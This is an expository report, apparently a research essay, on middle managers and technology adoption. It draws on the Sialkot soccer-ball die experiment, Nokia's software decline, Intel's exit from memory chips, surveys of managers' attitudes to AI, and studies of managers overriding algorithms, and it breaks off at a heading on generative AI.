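About 135 firms in the city of Sialkot make 30 million soccer balls a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. To cut them out, a worker places a metal die by hand on a sheet of artificial leather, and a hydraulic press pushes it through. Hexagons fit together and waste about 8% of a sheet, but pentagons do not, and even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24%.

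For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) needed a better method so that they could study how it spreads. They paid a consultant $4,125 to improve the process, but he failed. One of the researchers then noticed a different arrangement of pentagons in an online video of a Chinese factory, and he and an architect designed a hand-held die that used it. The researchers learned only afterwards that mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990.

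The new die raised the number of pentagons per sheet from about 250 to at least 272. This cut the typical firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins are about 8%. Cutters had to place the die more carefully, which slowed the work. But even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, the median firm would still save 0.82% of its costs, about a tenth of its profit. It would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

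In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random, with a blueprint and a demonstration. They expected the firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Meanwhile, one of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, had ordered 32 of the new dies.

That large firm also paid its cutters differently, with a monthly salary and a performance bonus, whereas over 90% of firms in the city paid a fixed sum per ball. When the researchers asked 18 of the firms that had not adopted the die for their main reason, ten said their cutters were unwilling to use it.

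The cutters had a financial reason to resist the new die. After a month's practice, they averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with it, against about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Because each sheet gave more pentagons, the time per pentagon rose by less, about 17%. Pentagons take up roughly a third of cutting time, so a cutter who earned a fixed sum per ball would make about 5% less per hour, while the owner kept everything the firm saved on material. Cutters who had not yet practised could not know that the loss would be so small.

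Some of them misled their employers. One owner told the research team that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately estimated 10 to 12, and cut 279 pentagons while the team timed him. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter repeated that he got "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner then told him to cut a sheet while he watched. The cutter cut 275 pentagons, and the firm adopted the die.

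Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners would trust a cutter's advice about a new tool even though the cutter has an obvious interest in the answer. In the model, the tool can be one of three kinds, and only the cutter can tell which.

| New tool | Owner's interest | Cutter's interest | Cutter's advice | Owner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves no material | Reject | Reject | "It's bad" | Reject |
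| Slower, saves material | Adopt | Reject | "It's bad" | Reject |
| Faster, saves no material | Adopt | Adopt | "It's good" | Adopt |

Suppose that 70% of new tools are slower and useless, 10% are slower but save material, and 20% are faster. A useless tool costs the owner $200, and a useful one of either kind earns $200. An owner who adopted every tool would lose $80 on average, so without advice it is better to adopt none. An owner who follows the cutter's advice adopts only the faster tools and earns $40 on average. With completely honest advice, the owner would earn $60. The owner is therefore better off listening to the cutter, even knowing that the cutter is biased, but will miss every slower tool that saves material.

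Sialkot's previous innovation fits the model. In 1994 firms began to replace a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. The two-pentagon die was much faster and so raised cutters' earnings. All 14 owners who could remember the date said they had switched within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. They were recalling events from about 20 years earlier, but the contrast with the new die is large.

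### What a month's pay changed

In September 2013 the researchers tested their explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They gave all 31 a reminder and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, they also explained to the owner that the cutters' pay discouraged them from using the die, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's pay. To earn the money, each worker had to show the owner within a month that he could use the new die well.

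Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the other group had. If the same five firms would have adopted without the bonus, there was about a 2% chance that all of them would be in the bonus group. One firm that had received only a reminder adopted the die in the following months, which narrowed the gap slightly. With so few firms, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

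The payments may have worked by covering the cost of switching. However, that cost was so low compared with the savings that, for nine in ten owners, refusing the die would have been reasonable only at interest rates of about 14% a month or more, whereas owners reported rates of 9% to 25% a year. Doubt about whether the die worked could explain more of the reluctance, but a cutter's bad report would create that doubt. The bonus also came with an explanation to the owner, free sheets to practise on and a return visit, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the money.

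One owner solved the problem without the economists by paying his cutter an extra 100 rupees, about a dollar, for days when the new die took him 15 minutes longer. The researchers later asked the other owners why they had not tied pay to the die. Six of the 18 who answered said workers would expect extra payments for later changes. Others thought the payment would seem unfair, and some had never considered it. Most cutters felt it was not their place to suggest how the owner should pay them. The insurer's executives might hesitate for the same reason as the six owners, since a manager who received $200,000 for accepting one system would expect to negotiate over the next.

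The cutters who blocked the die were workers with no staff to assign, no budget and no proposals to filter. The experiment therefore tests only one of a middle manager's powers, the ability of the person who knows a tool best to talk a superior out of it. Such advice cannot explain every owner's decision in Sialkot, since only 10 of 22 owners said they had asked their head cutter's opinion. All three owners whose cutter recommended the die adopted it, and four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not.

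It is also unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a big company. The median firm in Sialkot had about 25 employees, and an owner who doubted a cutter's word could go and watch him work. The insurer's executives are much further from the work, but they have a finance department, a software supplier eager to contradict the head of claims, and other regional offices for comparison. A manager who fears losing half a department also has more at stake than a cutter who fears losing 5% of an hourly wage, so a month's pay might not be enough to win the manager's cooperation.

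### Nokia's phone software

At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of the smartphones sold in the world. Within four years it had given up developing its own smartphone software and turned to Microsoft, which later bought its phone business. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, trace part of the decline to what middle managers told their superiors between 2005 and 2010. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

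Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and saw the danger. The chief executive raised the need for a touch screen at every executive group meeting. But Symbian, Nokia's main phone software, was old and hard to work with, and MeeGo, its intended replacement, was years from completion. The executives demanded that the product and software units work faster.

Middle managers did not oppose the new phones, but they feared the superiors who had ordered them. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at subordinates in front of their colleagues, and another executive who hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganisations also forced managers to reapply for jobs at their own company. So they agreed to deadlines they thought impossible, faked progress in demonstrations and hid poor usability test results. One interviewee recalled that supervisors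 had told staff to move the points on a chart to make a project look better. A unit that expected a delay might keep quiet until another unit admitted one, and then ask for an extra six weeks.

The executives also chose whom to believe. One software manager said that whenever he called a deadline unrealistic, somebody else promised to meet it, and he lost responsibilities as a result. Favoring the most optimistic manager can mislead executives even if nobody lies. Suppose a job will take 18 months, and ten managers give honest estimates that range from 12 months to 24. If the executives give the job to the manager with the shortest estimate, they will expect it in 12 months and get it six months late.

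Few of Nokia's top managers could have caught the errors themselves, since none was a software engineer. One of them said that products were always described as one or two months away but came out one or two years late. Because each release seemed so close, the executives never began improvements that would have taken six months. Nokia's first touch-screen phone arrived about a year and a half late. The N97, launched in 2009 to beat the iPhone, worked so badly that one top manager called it a "total fiasco".

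Fear alone would not have been enough for Nokia's middle managers to deceive their superiors. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened his subordinates at Apple, but they could not easily deceive him because he worked closely on the iPhone and understood it well. The few middle managers at Nokia who were already well known and wealthy were more candid, although their superiors tended to ignore them. This suggests that concealment depends on how much a manager has to lose and how easily a superior can check.

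The cutters in Sialkot disparaged a good tool, while Nokia's managers reported that a failing project was succeeding. Either kind of false report could harm an AI project. A head of claims who dislikes the software might exaggerate its errors, and one who fears the executives might report a successful trial even though adjusters are correcting half the estimates in the evening. Executives who have been warned only about resistance would probably welcome the second report. Claims work is easier to check than unfinished phone software, though, because the insurer can compare the estimates with the final repair bills. Vuori and Huy expect fear to do less damage where superiors can see how the work is going.

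It is also doubtful that Nokia's managers were resisting in the strict sense, since their engineers may have been unable to build modern phone software in time. The managers' silence kept executives from finding this out while they could still hire more programmers, cut back the 40 to 50 phone projects they ran each year or buy software elsewhere.

### What interviews can prove

Vuori and Huy held their interviews between late 2012 and early 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. People who know how events turned out tend to remember warnings and motives that fit the outcome. To guard against this, the researchers asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed for specific occasions instead of general impressions, and compared the answers with documents. Some of the documents dated from the time of the events, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 news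 article about fear among Nokia's employees.

The researchers also showed their account to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. But the account is fairly kind to both groups, because it lets middle managers say they were too frightened to speak and top managers say nobody told them. When the researchers sent a summary to 331 former managers, 37 replied, nearly all in agreement, but those who disagreed may not have bothered to reply.

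The interviews are good evidence that managers hid bad news, because people had little reason to invent their own dishonesty, and superiors and subordinates described the same deception. They are much weaker evidence that hiding it made Nokia lose the market. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones fell from 38% to 29%. Motorola's fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%, so established phone makers were losing share whether or not their managers were afraid. Samsung launched its first phone with Google's Android software in 2009, and its share of smartphones doubled from 4% that year to 8% in 2010. Nokia's top managers had decided to keep their own software. Better reports from below might have changed their minds earlier, but there is no way to test this.

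A study of a single company also cannot show how often fear hides bad news. Vuori and Huy chose Nokia because it was an extreme case, in which strong pressure would make emotions easier to see. They do not claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to pick companies without knowing how each one turned out.

### Intel's memory chips

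Middle managers at Intel used the same powers to the opposite effect. Intel had invented the dynamic random access memory chip, or DRAM, which holds a computer's working data, and it long thought of itself as "the DRAM company" (Burgelman, 1991, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*). By the early 1980s, Japanese competitors had more automated factories and controlled their processes better, so they made fewer defective chips and had lower costs. At the end of 1984, Intel's top managers were still considering whether to leave the business, and in 1985 they decided to leave.

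By then, middle managers had already moved most of the factories to other products. Intel's production planners allocated capacity by each product's profit per silicon wafer, the thin disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. If a wafer of memory chips earned $1,000 and a wafer of microprocessors $3,000, a planner could give a free slot to microprocessors without having an opinion on strategy. Month by month, the planners gave more capacity to microprocessors. Andrew Grove, Intel's president at the time, later wrote that only one of its eight factories was still making memory chips when the top managers decided to stop. *Progress model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) describes the exit as a process in which different levels of management redirected the company's resources and skills towards more promising products.

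Intel's top managers were slower partly because it had been a memory company. In the late 1970s, "Intel still stood for memories", Grove wrote in a passage that Commoncog quotes. The first hints that it should leave the memory business came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had mocked them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996). Burgelman, who taught at Stanford, argued that such warnings usually come from middle managers or the sales force because they spend more time outside the company. At Nokia, by contrast, top managers met customers and watched competitors, while middle managers focused mainly on what their superiors wanted.

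Intel's planners had quietly taken resources away from memory chips, which their superiors still regarded as the heart of the company. If memory chips had recovered and microprocessors had failed, business schools might now teach the story as an example of middle managers undermining a strategy. But the planners were only following a company rule, which happened to favour microprocessors, the newer product.

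A rule like this can lead to the wrong decision if it relies on the wrong figures. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, notes that Grove judged the memory business on its full costs, including its share of general overheads, instead of only the costs it directly caused. Suppose a product brings in $100 million, causes $90 million of direct costs and carries $20 million of the company's overheads. It appears to lose $10 million. But if the company drops it and the overheads remain, the company is $10 million worse off, unless the factories can make something more profitable. Intel's factories could make microprocessors, so leaving memory was probably right by either method, but a company without that alternative could have made a mistake by relying on full costs.

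The evidence on Intel also has weaknesses. Grove worked with Burgelman to analyze events he had taken part in, and the case became famous because the decision turned out so well. But it depends less on memory than the Nokia study, because factory counts are on record, while the Nokia interviewers had to rely on managers' accounts of their own fear.

The planners also needed no courage or bonus to favour the new product, because it already ranked higher on the measure they ordinarily used. If the insurer sent more new claims to the regional offices that settled them at the lowest total cost, the office that used the software best would receive more work each month, whatever its head thought of AI. If it instead allocated claims by the average time adjusters spend on each one, more work would go to the offices that used the software least.

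## Are middle managers resisting AI now?

The cutters in Sialkot and the managers at Nokia show that employees below senior management can hold a technology back. It is harder to tell whether middle managers are doing this with AI, because most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys. Many of these surveys are run by consultancies, pollsters and software companies that sell advice or tools to companies that accept their findings. Few of the surveys asked middle managers about their own behavior.

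### Whom the surveys asked

Gallup, a polling company that also sells management advice, published Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, which lists "resistance from middle managers and frontline employees" among the usual bottlenecks but gives no figure for it. In organisations that had begun to introduce AI, 28% of the employees Gallup surveyed strongly agreed that their manager actively supported the team's use of it. The other 72% may include people whose manager blocks AI, but also people whose manager has never mentioned it.

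Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 2.1 times as likely as others to use AI at least a few times a week, and 8.8 times as likely to strongly agree that it gave them more chances to do what they do best. Some people choose the strongest answer to every question, which would inflate the second ratio more than the first. Even the first may partly reflect managers who support AI because it suits their team's work. Differences in that work could justify both enthusiasm from a head of marketing and indifference from a head of building maintenance.

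Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2026) found in *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It’s Costing Companies* that middle managers at large American companies were more cautious about AI than executives and reported lower returns from it. Puntoni and Tambe are professors at the Wharton School, and Korst founded an AI consultancy, according to Schachter (2026) in *AI implementation is suffering because top executives and middle managers aren’t aligned*.

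A low estimate of the returns from AI is an opinion, not resistance, and it may be accurate. Suppose an adjuster at the car insurer takes 30 minutes to estimate damage from photographs, and the software takes seconds. The executives may count a saving of 30 minutes per claim. But if the adjuster spends 20 minutes checking each estimate and redoes one in ten from scratch, the saving is only 7 minutes on average. The head of claims sees the checking and would report a lower return without opposing the software. Korst and colleagues, quoted in Advisory Board's *5 ways executives and managers can align on AI* (2026), put much of the responsibility on executives, who they say must acknowledge "the conditions they have created".

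Executives may also blame managers because they overestimate how enthusiastic other employees are about AI. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They’re Wrong*, by Lovich, Meier and Taylor, reports a BCG survey in which leaders overestimated employees' enthusiasm more than twofold. Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI* gives the figures: 76% of executives thought employees were enthusiastic, and 31% of frontline employees agreed. An executive who thinks the staff are eager, but sees them using little AI, is likely to suspect the managers in between of resisting it.

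The consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed more than 1,300 senior and human-resources leaders, including chief executives and board members, and published the results in October 2026. Only 6% thought their top executives were fully prepared to lead an AI-driven transformation, according to *Middle managers are carrying AI change that executives aren’t ready to lead* (Lin, 2026). Two-thirds expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing daily work. These answers describe what leaders expect of managers, so they are some evidence that managers are overloaded but almost no evidence that they are resisting AI.

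*47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries, presented at a London conference by Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives. Among workers whose employers expected them to use AI, 47% were actively resisting it, mainly for fear of losing their jobs. Blake does not explain what counted as resisting. *Can AI improve employee wellbeing?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a milder finding from the same conference. Employees agreed that AI was good for their organisation but were less convinced that it was good for them.

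The 47% also covers only employees whose employers expect them to use AI. In Australia, Gartner (2026) found that this group made up 38% of employees. If that share held everywhere, resisters would make up about 18% of all workers. Among the Australians in the group, who numbered only about 220, 86% also used personal AI tools for work. If 47% of them were resisting as well, at least a third would be doing both, perhaps because they objected to their employer's tools or plans rather than to AI.

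Ten months earlier, in December 2025, Gartner (2025) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. It announced that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It also said that executives were wrong to blame workforce resistance, and that the problem was often their own haste. In a survey of 2,986 employees, 37% said they did not use AI, although they could, because their co-workers weren't using it. Attitudes may have hardened since, but neither result concerns middle managers.

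Gartner (2026) reported in March that 46% of managers were experimenting with AI to improve their work, compared with 26% of employees, which suggests that managers are not resisting it. But a manager who likes using AI to draft reports may still dread AI that would halve the department. The insurer's head of claims, for example, could use a chatbot every day and still stall the rollout of the claims software.

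### What factory managers blamed

In the 2021 survey that McElheran and colleagues used, the US Census Bureau, which does not sell advice, also asked factories what had prevented or delayed their use of AI.

| Answer | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| Difficulty finding a use for AI | 28% |
| Lack of AI expertise at the plant | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
| No barriers, AI widely used | 6% |
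| Uncertainty about regulations or standards | 1% |

The law required plants to answer, and 68% did. The respondents were typically plant managers, who are middle managers in a company with many plants. "Employees' attitudes" therefore probably means the attitudes of the respondent's subordinates. None of the answers covers the manager's own reluctance, and a reluctant manager would more likely have blamed cost or said that AI had no use.

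Even if every plant manager who saw no use for AI was hiding reluctance, reluctance and employees' attitudes would account for 37% of plants, fewer than the 43% that named cost. But some complaints about cost may be excuses too, and there is no way to tell from the form. Cost was probably also a bigger obstacle for factories in 2021, when their AI often meant cameras, robots and specially trained models, than it is now for an office that can rent a chatbot.

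The survey also recorded what the plants did, which is better evidence than opinion. Plants that tied pay to production targets, promoted people mainly on performance and quickly moved or dismissed poor performers used less AI than otherwise similar plants. People with bonuses at stake may have avoided AI because it lowers output at first, or these plants may have seen less need for it. Unionised plants used more AI, which counts against the idea that organised opposition from workers was a major obstacle.

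### Overload, blame and unclear orders

Managers may delay adopting AI because they lack time. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes 18 interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two large consulting firms. With AI, junior consultants could do desk research in 30 minutes that had once taken days. Their managers then had to catch "workslop", AI-generated work that looks professional but has little substance. The managers also had to coach their teams in using AI and answer clients' questions about it, while their delivery targets stayed the same or rose.

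Suppose a manager has five juniors who each write two reports a week, and each report takes an hour to check. If AI lets each junior write four, the manager's checking rises from 10 hours a week to 20. If the AI-written reports are weaker and take an hour and a half to check, it rises to 30. The team can deliver only as many reports as the manager can check, so a manager who restricts AI to a few reports is not necessarily the obstacle they appear to be.

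The article also cites Gallup figures showing that managers' engagement fell from 30% in 2023 to 22% in 2025, the steepest drop of any employee group. Many companies had already removed layers of management, leaving each remaining manager with more people to supervise. However, 18 interviews at two firms can show how overload arises but not how common it is. Managers also have reason to describe themselves as overworked rather than unwilling.

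Checking AI's work makes managers answerable for its mistakes. At the two consulting firms, managers decided team by team when AI output was good enough, because they had no firm-wide standard. Suppose the insurer's adjusters misjudge 40 claims in a thousand and the software misjudges 30. The insurer would gain by switching, but the head of claims, who approved the software, may have to answer for all 30 errors, whereas many adjusters share the blame for the 40. If the executives do not say who is responsible, the head of claims has good reason to delay the switch.

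Executives' instructions are often vague. Lin reports a Gallup finding that in May 2026, 47% of American employees said their employer had begun to introduce AI, but only 25% had heard a clear plan for it. Susan De La Vega, a senior vice president at Korn Ferry, told Fortune that managers end up defending "AI mandates that they had no say in". Korn Ferry sells help with such problems, but the Gallup figures support her claim.

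Senior staff and managers may disagree about what AI is for. Gartner asked how employees should spend an hour that AI had saved them. Among 114 HR leaders, 55% wanted it spent on special projects outside the employee's main job, but only 28% of 1,973 managers would give such projects priority. Only 7% of the HR leaders' organisations had guidelines on how to use the saved time. A head of claims who used the hour to clear a backlog would be using AI sensibly, but an executive waiting for special projects would see no result.

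Some managers may lack the skills or a good enough tool. Gartner (2025) reported that only 8% of HR leaders thought their managers could use AI effectively. That may be too harsh, given how many managers use AI themselves, but using a tool is easier than reorganising a team around it. Only 45% of managers told Gartner that AI had improved their team's work as much as they expected. Delays may also begin elsewhere in the company. Blake writes that security reviews of AI tools can take 11 weeks, and the manager whose team wants the tool seldom controls them.

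### Telling resistance from inability

Most behaviour reported as resistance also has an innocent explanation. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, cites a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers by Workplace Intelligence and Writer, which sells AI software to companies. Three in ten met the survey's definition of sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, which included refusing to use the tools, deliberately producing poor work with them, and entering confidential information into unapproved AI tools. The last of these is more typical of an impatient user than of an opponent.

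Quieter forms of resistance are harder to classify. Aram Arslanian, who runs a leadership consultancy, told Smith that some employees appear to comply and accept feedback but keep undermining the project. Blake describes organisations that demand near-perfect accuracy before they let an AI tool out of testing, so the trial never ends. Employees who are silent about AI may even be using it. At the two consulting firms, some employees did not admit to using AI, because their employers still judged them by personal effort.

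A company could learn more by changing one condition at a time and watching how managers respond. The table shows the responses it should expect from a manager who is only unwilling and from one who is only unable.

| What the company could check | Unwilling manager | Unable manager |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI after extra time, training and clear instructions | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Use of AI after a new bonus rule removes the manager's loss | Rises | Hardly changes |
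| The manager's account of the software's errors, compared with final repair bills | Exaggerated | Roughly accurate |
| Which offices lag behind with the same software | Those whose heads have most to lose | Those with the least time, data or training |

None of the surveys provides this kind of evidence. An experiment by Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, comes closest, because it changed one possible motive while keeping everything else the same. It had university funding, so no sponsor had anything to sell. In November 2025 the researchers recruited 1,995 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three randomly assigned videos, which lasted about two minutes. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, one summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, and one summarised evidence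 that it displaces workers.

The managers were not reluctant about AI before the videos. About 70% expected their team to use more of it over the next year, and fewer than 3% expected less. About three-quarters said their executives gave AI moderate or strong support.

The video about job losses reduced managers' willingness to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of these managers scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half one would expect if the video had no effect. Random assignment should have spread skill, workload and good tools evenly across the groups, so inability to use AI cannot explain the difference. The managers also scaled back their staffing plans, so they were not planning to protect jobs by hiring instead. Willingness to adopt AI fell most among those who had been planning to hire.

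The productivity video had no effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI. Only managers whose teams seldom used AI became more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Merritt and colleagues estimate that the managers were less willing about equally because they saw fewer benefits in AI and because they saw more risks. A warning about jobs therefore seems to have made managers think AI was less useful. This makes other surveys harder to interpret. In Gallup's survey, 44% of employees who did not use AI said the main reason was that they did not believe it could help with their work, and only 11% said they did not want to change how they worked. Some of the 44% may have doubted AI's usefulness partly because they felt threatened by it, and so may some plant managers who saw no use for AI in 2021.

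The experiment shows that fear of job losses can make managers pull back from AI, but not that it is already doing so. Managers answered right after the video, so their stated intentions may not have lasted. Participants ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, and the researchers recruited them through a website whose paid users tend to be more comfortable with technology than most people. On present evidence, middle managers are more cautious about AI than executives and use it more than their staff do, but nobody has measured how often they obstruct it.

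No study cited here follows a manager through a real AI project, but a large company could run its own test. If the insurer has 120 claims team leaders, it could divide them at random into three groups of 40. One group would get training and a lighter workload, another would get a guarantee that the software would not reduce their pay, and the third would continue as before. After six months, the insurer could count how many claims each team settled without an adjuster redoing the estimate by hand. If only the guarantee raised the number, the team leaders were probably already able to use the software.

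## When managers overrule an algorithm, are they usually wrong?

A middle manager's resistance harms the firm only when the manager is mistaken, since keeping out a bad system saves money. Surveys can't show how often managers are mistaken, because they measure opinions of AI and not the results of managers' decisions. Some reluctance has probably been sensible. Older American factories lost productivity after adopting AI, and a plant manager who waited may have avoided that loss.

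The best evidence comes from studies of overrides, where a person with authority departs from an algorithm's recommendation. Firms often record both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can compare the results. Most of these studies cover predictive algorithms from before 2025, which scored or ranked cases but could not write, converse or carry out a task.

### Hiring, inspections and stock

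Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and recruiters could follow or ignore the rating. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about a quarter longer.

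The researchers counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one (a yellow over a green, or a red over a yellow or green). They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the recruiter could have made. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs. A recruiter who hires four greens and one yellow makes six exceptions, because six greens went unhired. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

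Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, new staff stayed 6% to 7% less time, or roughly six days for the median worker. The test also helped less at offices that made more exceptions. It increased job tenure by about 26% at an office with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

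The study was observational, and its records did not show job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who ignored the test. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the firms measured output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people either.

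Restaurant inspectors in a large American city rejected good advice even though nobody had told them it came from an algorithm. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the city's trial from early 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they each planned to visit. The city then added the top choices of two algorithms and shuffled each list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other was a more complex model that also used Yelp reviews.

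The city gave each violation one, two or five points, depending on severity. In the study's 2022 draft, Glaeser and colleagues report that restaurants only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and that either algorithm's choices averaged about five points more. The simple average did as well as the complex model. But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had put in the top 20, and only 27% to 29% of those that one of the algorithms alone had put there.

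The inspectors most often cited distance as their reason, but an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often nearer than the one they went to next. They also did not concentrate on overdue inspections or the most serious violations. This evidence is limited because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were, and a restaurant's past score depends partly on how strict its last inspector was.

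*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer. A software tool flagged products that particular shops should stop selling, and merchants, the managers who decide what shops stock, could choose to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of shops and the merchant in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

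In a later experiment at an American car-parts chain, profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm than when the algorithm worked alone (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). One plausible reason for the difference from the earlier result is that these merchants corrected the algorithm's inputs and left the calculation to it, whereas the earlier ones rejected its output. The paper's web appendix shows that the tenth of products with the highest gross margin provided 66% of the gain. Among some products that earned little, the merchants' changes lost money.

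Evidence from other fields is similarly divided. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Sales forecasters did better in *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Goodwin and De Baets), which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products.

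### How a poor record can still pay

Overrides that are wrong more often than right usually cost the firm money. Suppose the car insurer's head of claims overrules 100 of the software's damage estimates a month and is right on 30 of them. If each correct override saves $500 and each mistaken one costs $500, the firm loses $20,000 a month.

| | 30 correct overrides | 70 mistaken overrides | Result for the month |
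|---|---|---|---|
| All the errors are ordinary | $15,000 saved | $35,000 lost | $20,000 loss |
| One correct override stops a $40,000 fraud | $54,500 saved | $35,000 lost | $19,500 gain |

The manager is right 30% of the time in both rows. If such a fraud turned up only every other month, the overrides would roughly break even, and an executive who judged the manager on a single month would be wrong about half the time. The manager can also exploit this uncertainty by claiming to guard against disaster, which is hard to disprove. A fair test is whether the manager can name the large losses that past overrides prevented.

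Unsupervised algorithms do occasionally cause large losses. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* cites automatic pricing software that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. But a minimum price set in advance would have prevented that error more cheaply than a manager checking every price. Human review is most valuable for preventing losses that nobody thought to write a rule against.

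A 30% record is also a poor measure of the manager's general competence, because it covers only disagreements. Suppose the manager and the software agree on 900 of 1,000 claims and are both right on 880 of them. If the manager is right on 30 of the other 100 and the software on 70, the manager is right on 910 claims overall and the software on 950. The manager is nearly as accurate as the software but should still not overrule it, unless some of those 30 claims would be expensive to get wrong.

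### What good overrides have in common

The clearest reason to overrule an algorithm is to use information it lacks. A change based on a hunch merely adds a second source of error. Kesavan and colleagues express this by comparing two quantities: ε, the error in the algorithm's forecast, and η, the merchant's change to it. The variance of the final error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

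A merchant's change to the algorithm's forecast (η) adds its own variance, var(η). The change makes the forecast more accurate only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error (ε) to outweigh this, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, so the merchants knew something useful. Merchants with some private information can still fail to improve accuracy if they also change forecasts when they have none.

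People often fail to distinguish cases where they know something the algorithm doesn't from cases where they are only guessing. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of recent research in the journal Management Science, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own view with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time. Suppose the software estimates a repair at $2,000, and a claims manager thinks it will cost $3,000 and always splits the difference. If the manager has seen a bent frame that the photographs missed, the true cost is $3,000 and the compromise is $500 too low. If the manager is only guessing, the true cost is $2,000 and the compromise is $500 too high. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could see when they knew something it didn't.

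Managers also have an advantage when conditions change, because a predictive algorithm learns from the past. In the 2025 car-parts experiment, merchants' changes cut the average squared forecasting error by about 60% for growing products but hardly affected it for established ones. At the insurer, the head of claims would probably beat the software for a while after a new car model arrived with expensive sensors in its bumpers. After a few thousand repair bills, a retrained system should catch up, but the manager may not notice and may keep overruling it.

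Managers who never learn how their overrides turn out cannot tell whether they were wrong. The recruiters in the hiring study seldom supervised the people they hired, and an inspector who skips a restaurant never learns what an inspection would have found. The survey also describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which 754 managers could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. Managers who received feedback on their own hiring performance chose the algorithm 50% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. Many had apparently overestimated their own judgment.

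When hiring for simple jobs, managers also know little that a test cannot measure. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled or complex work, and that taking away their discretion could demoralise them. The head of claims deals with simpler cases, such as a scratched door, and more complex ones, such as an injury claim with conflicting witnesses.

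### Generative AI and agents

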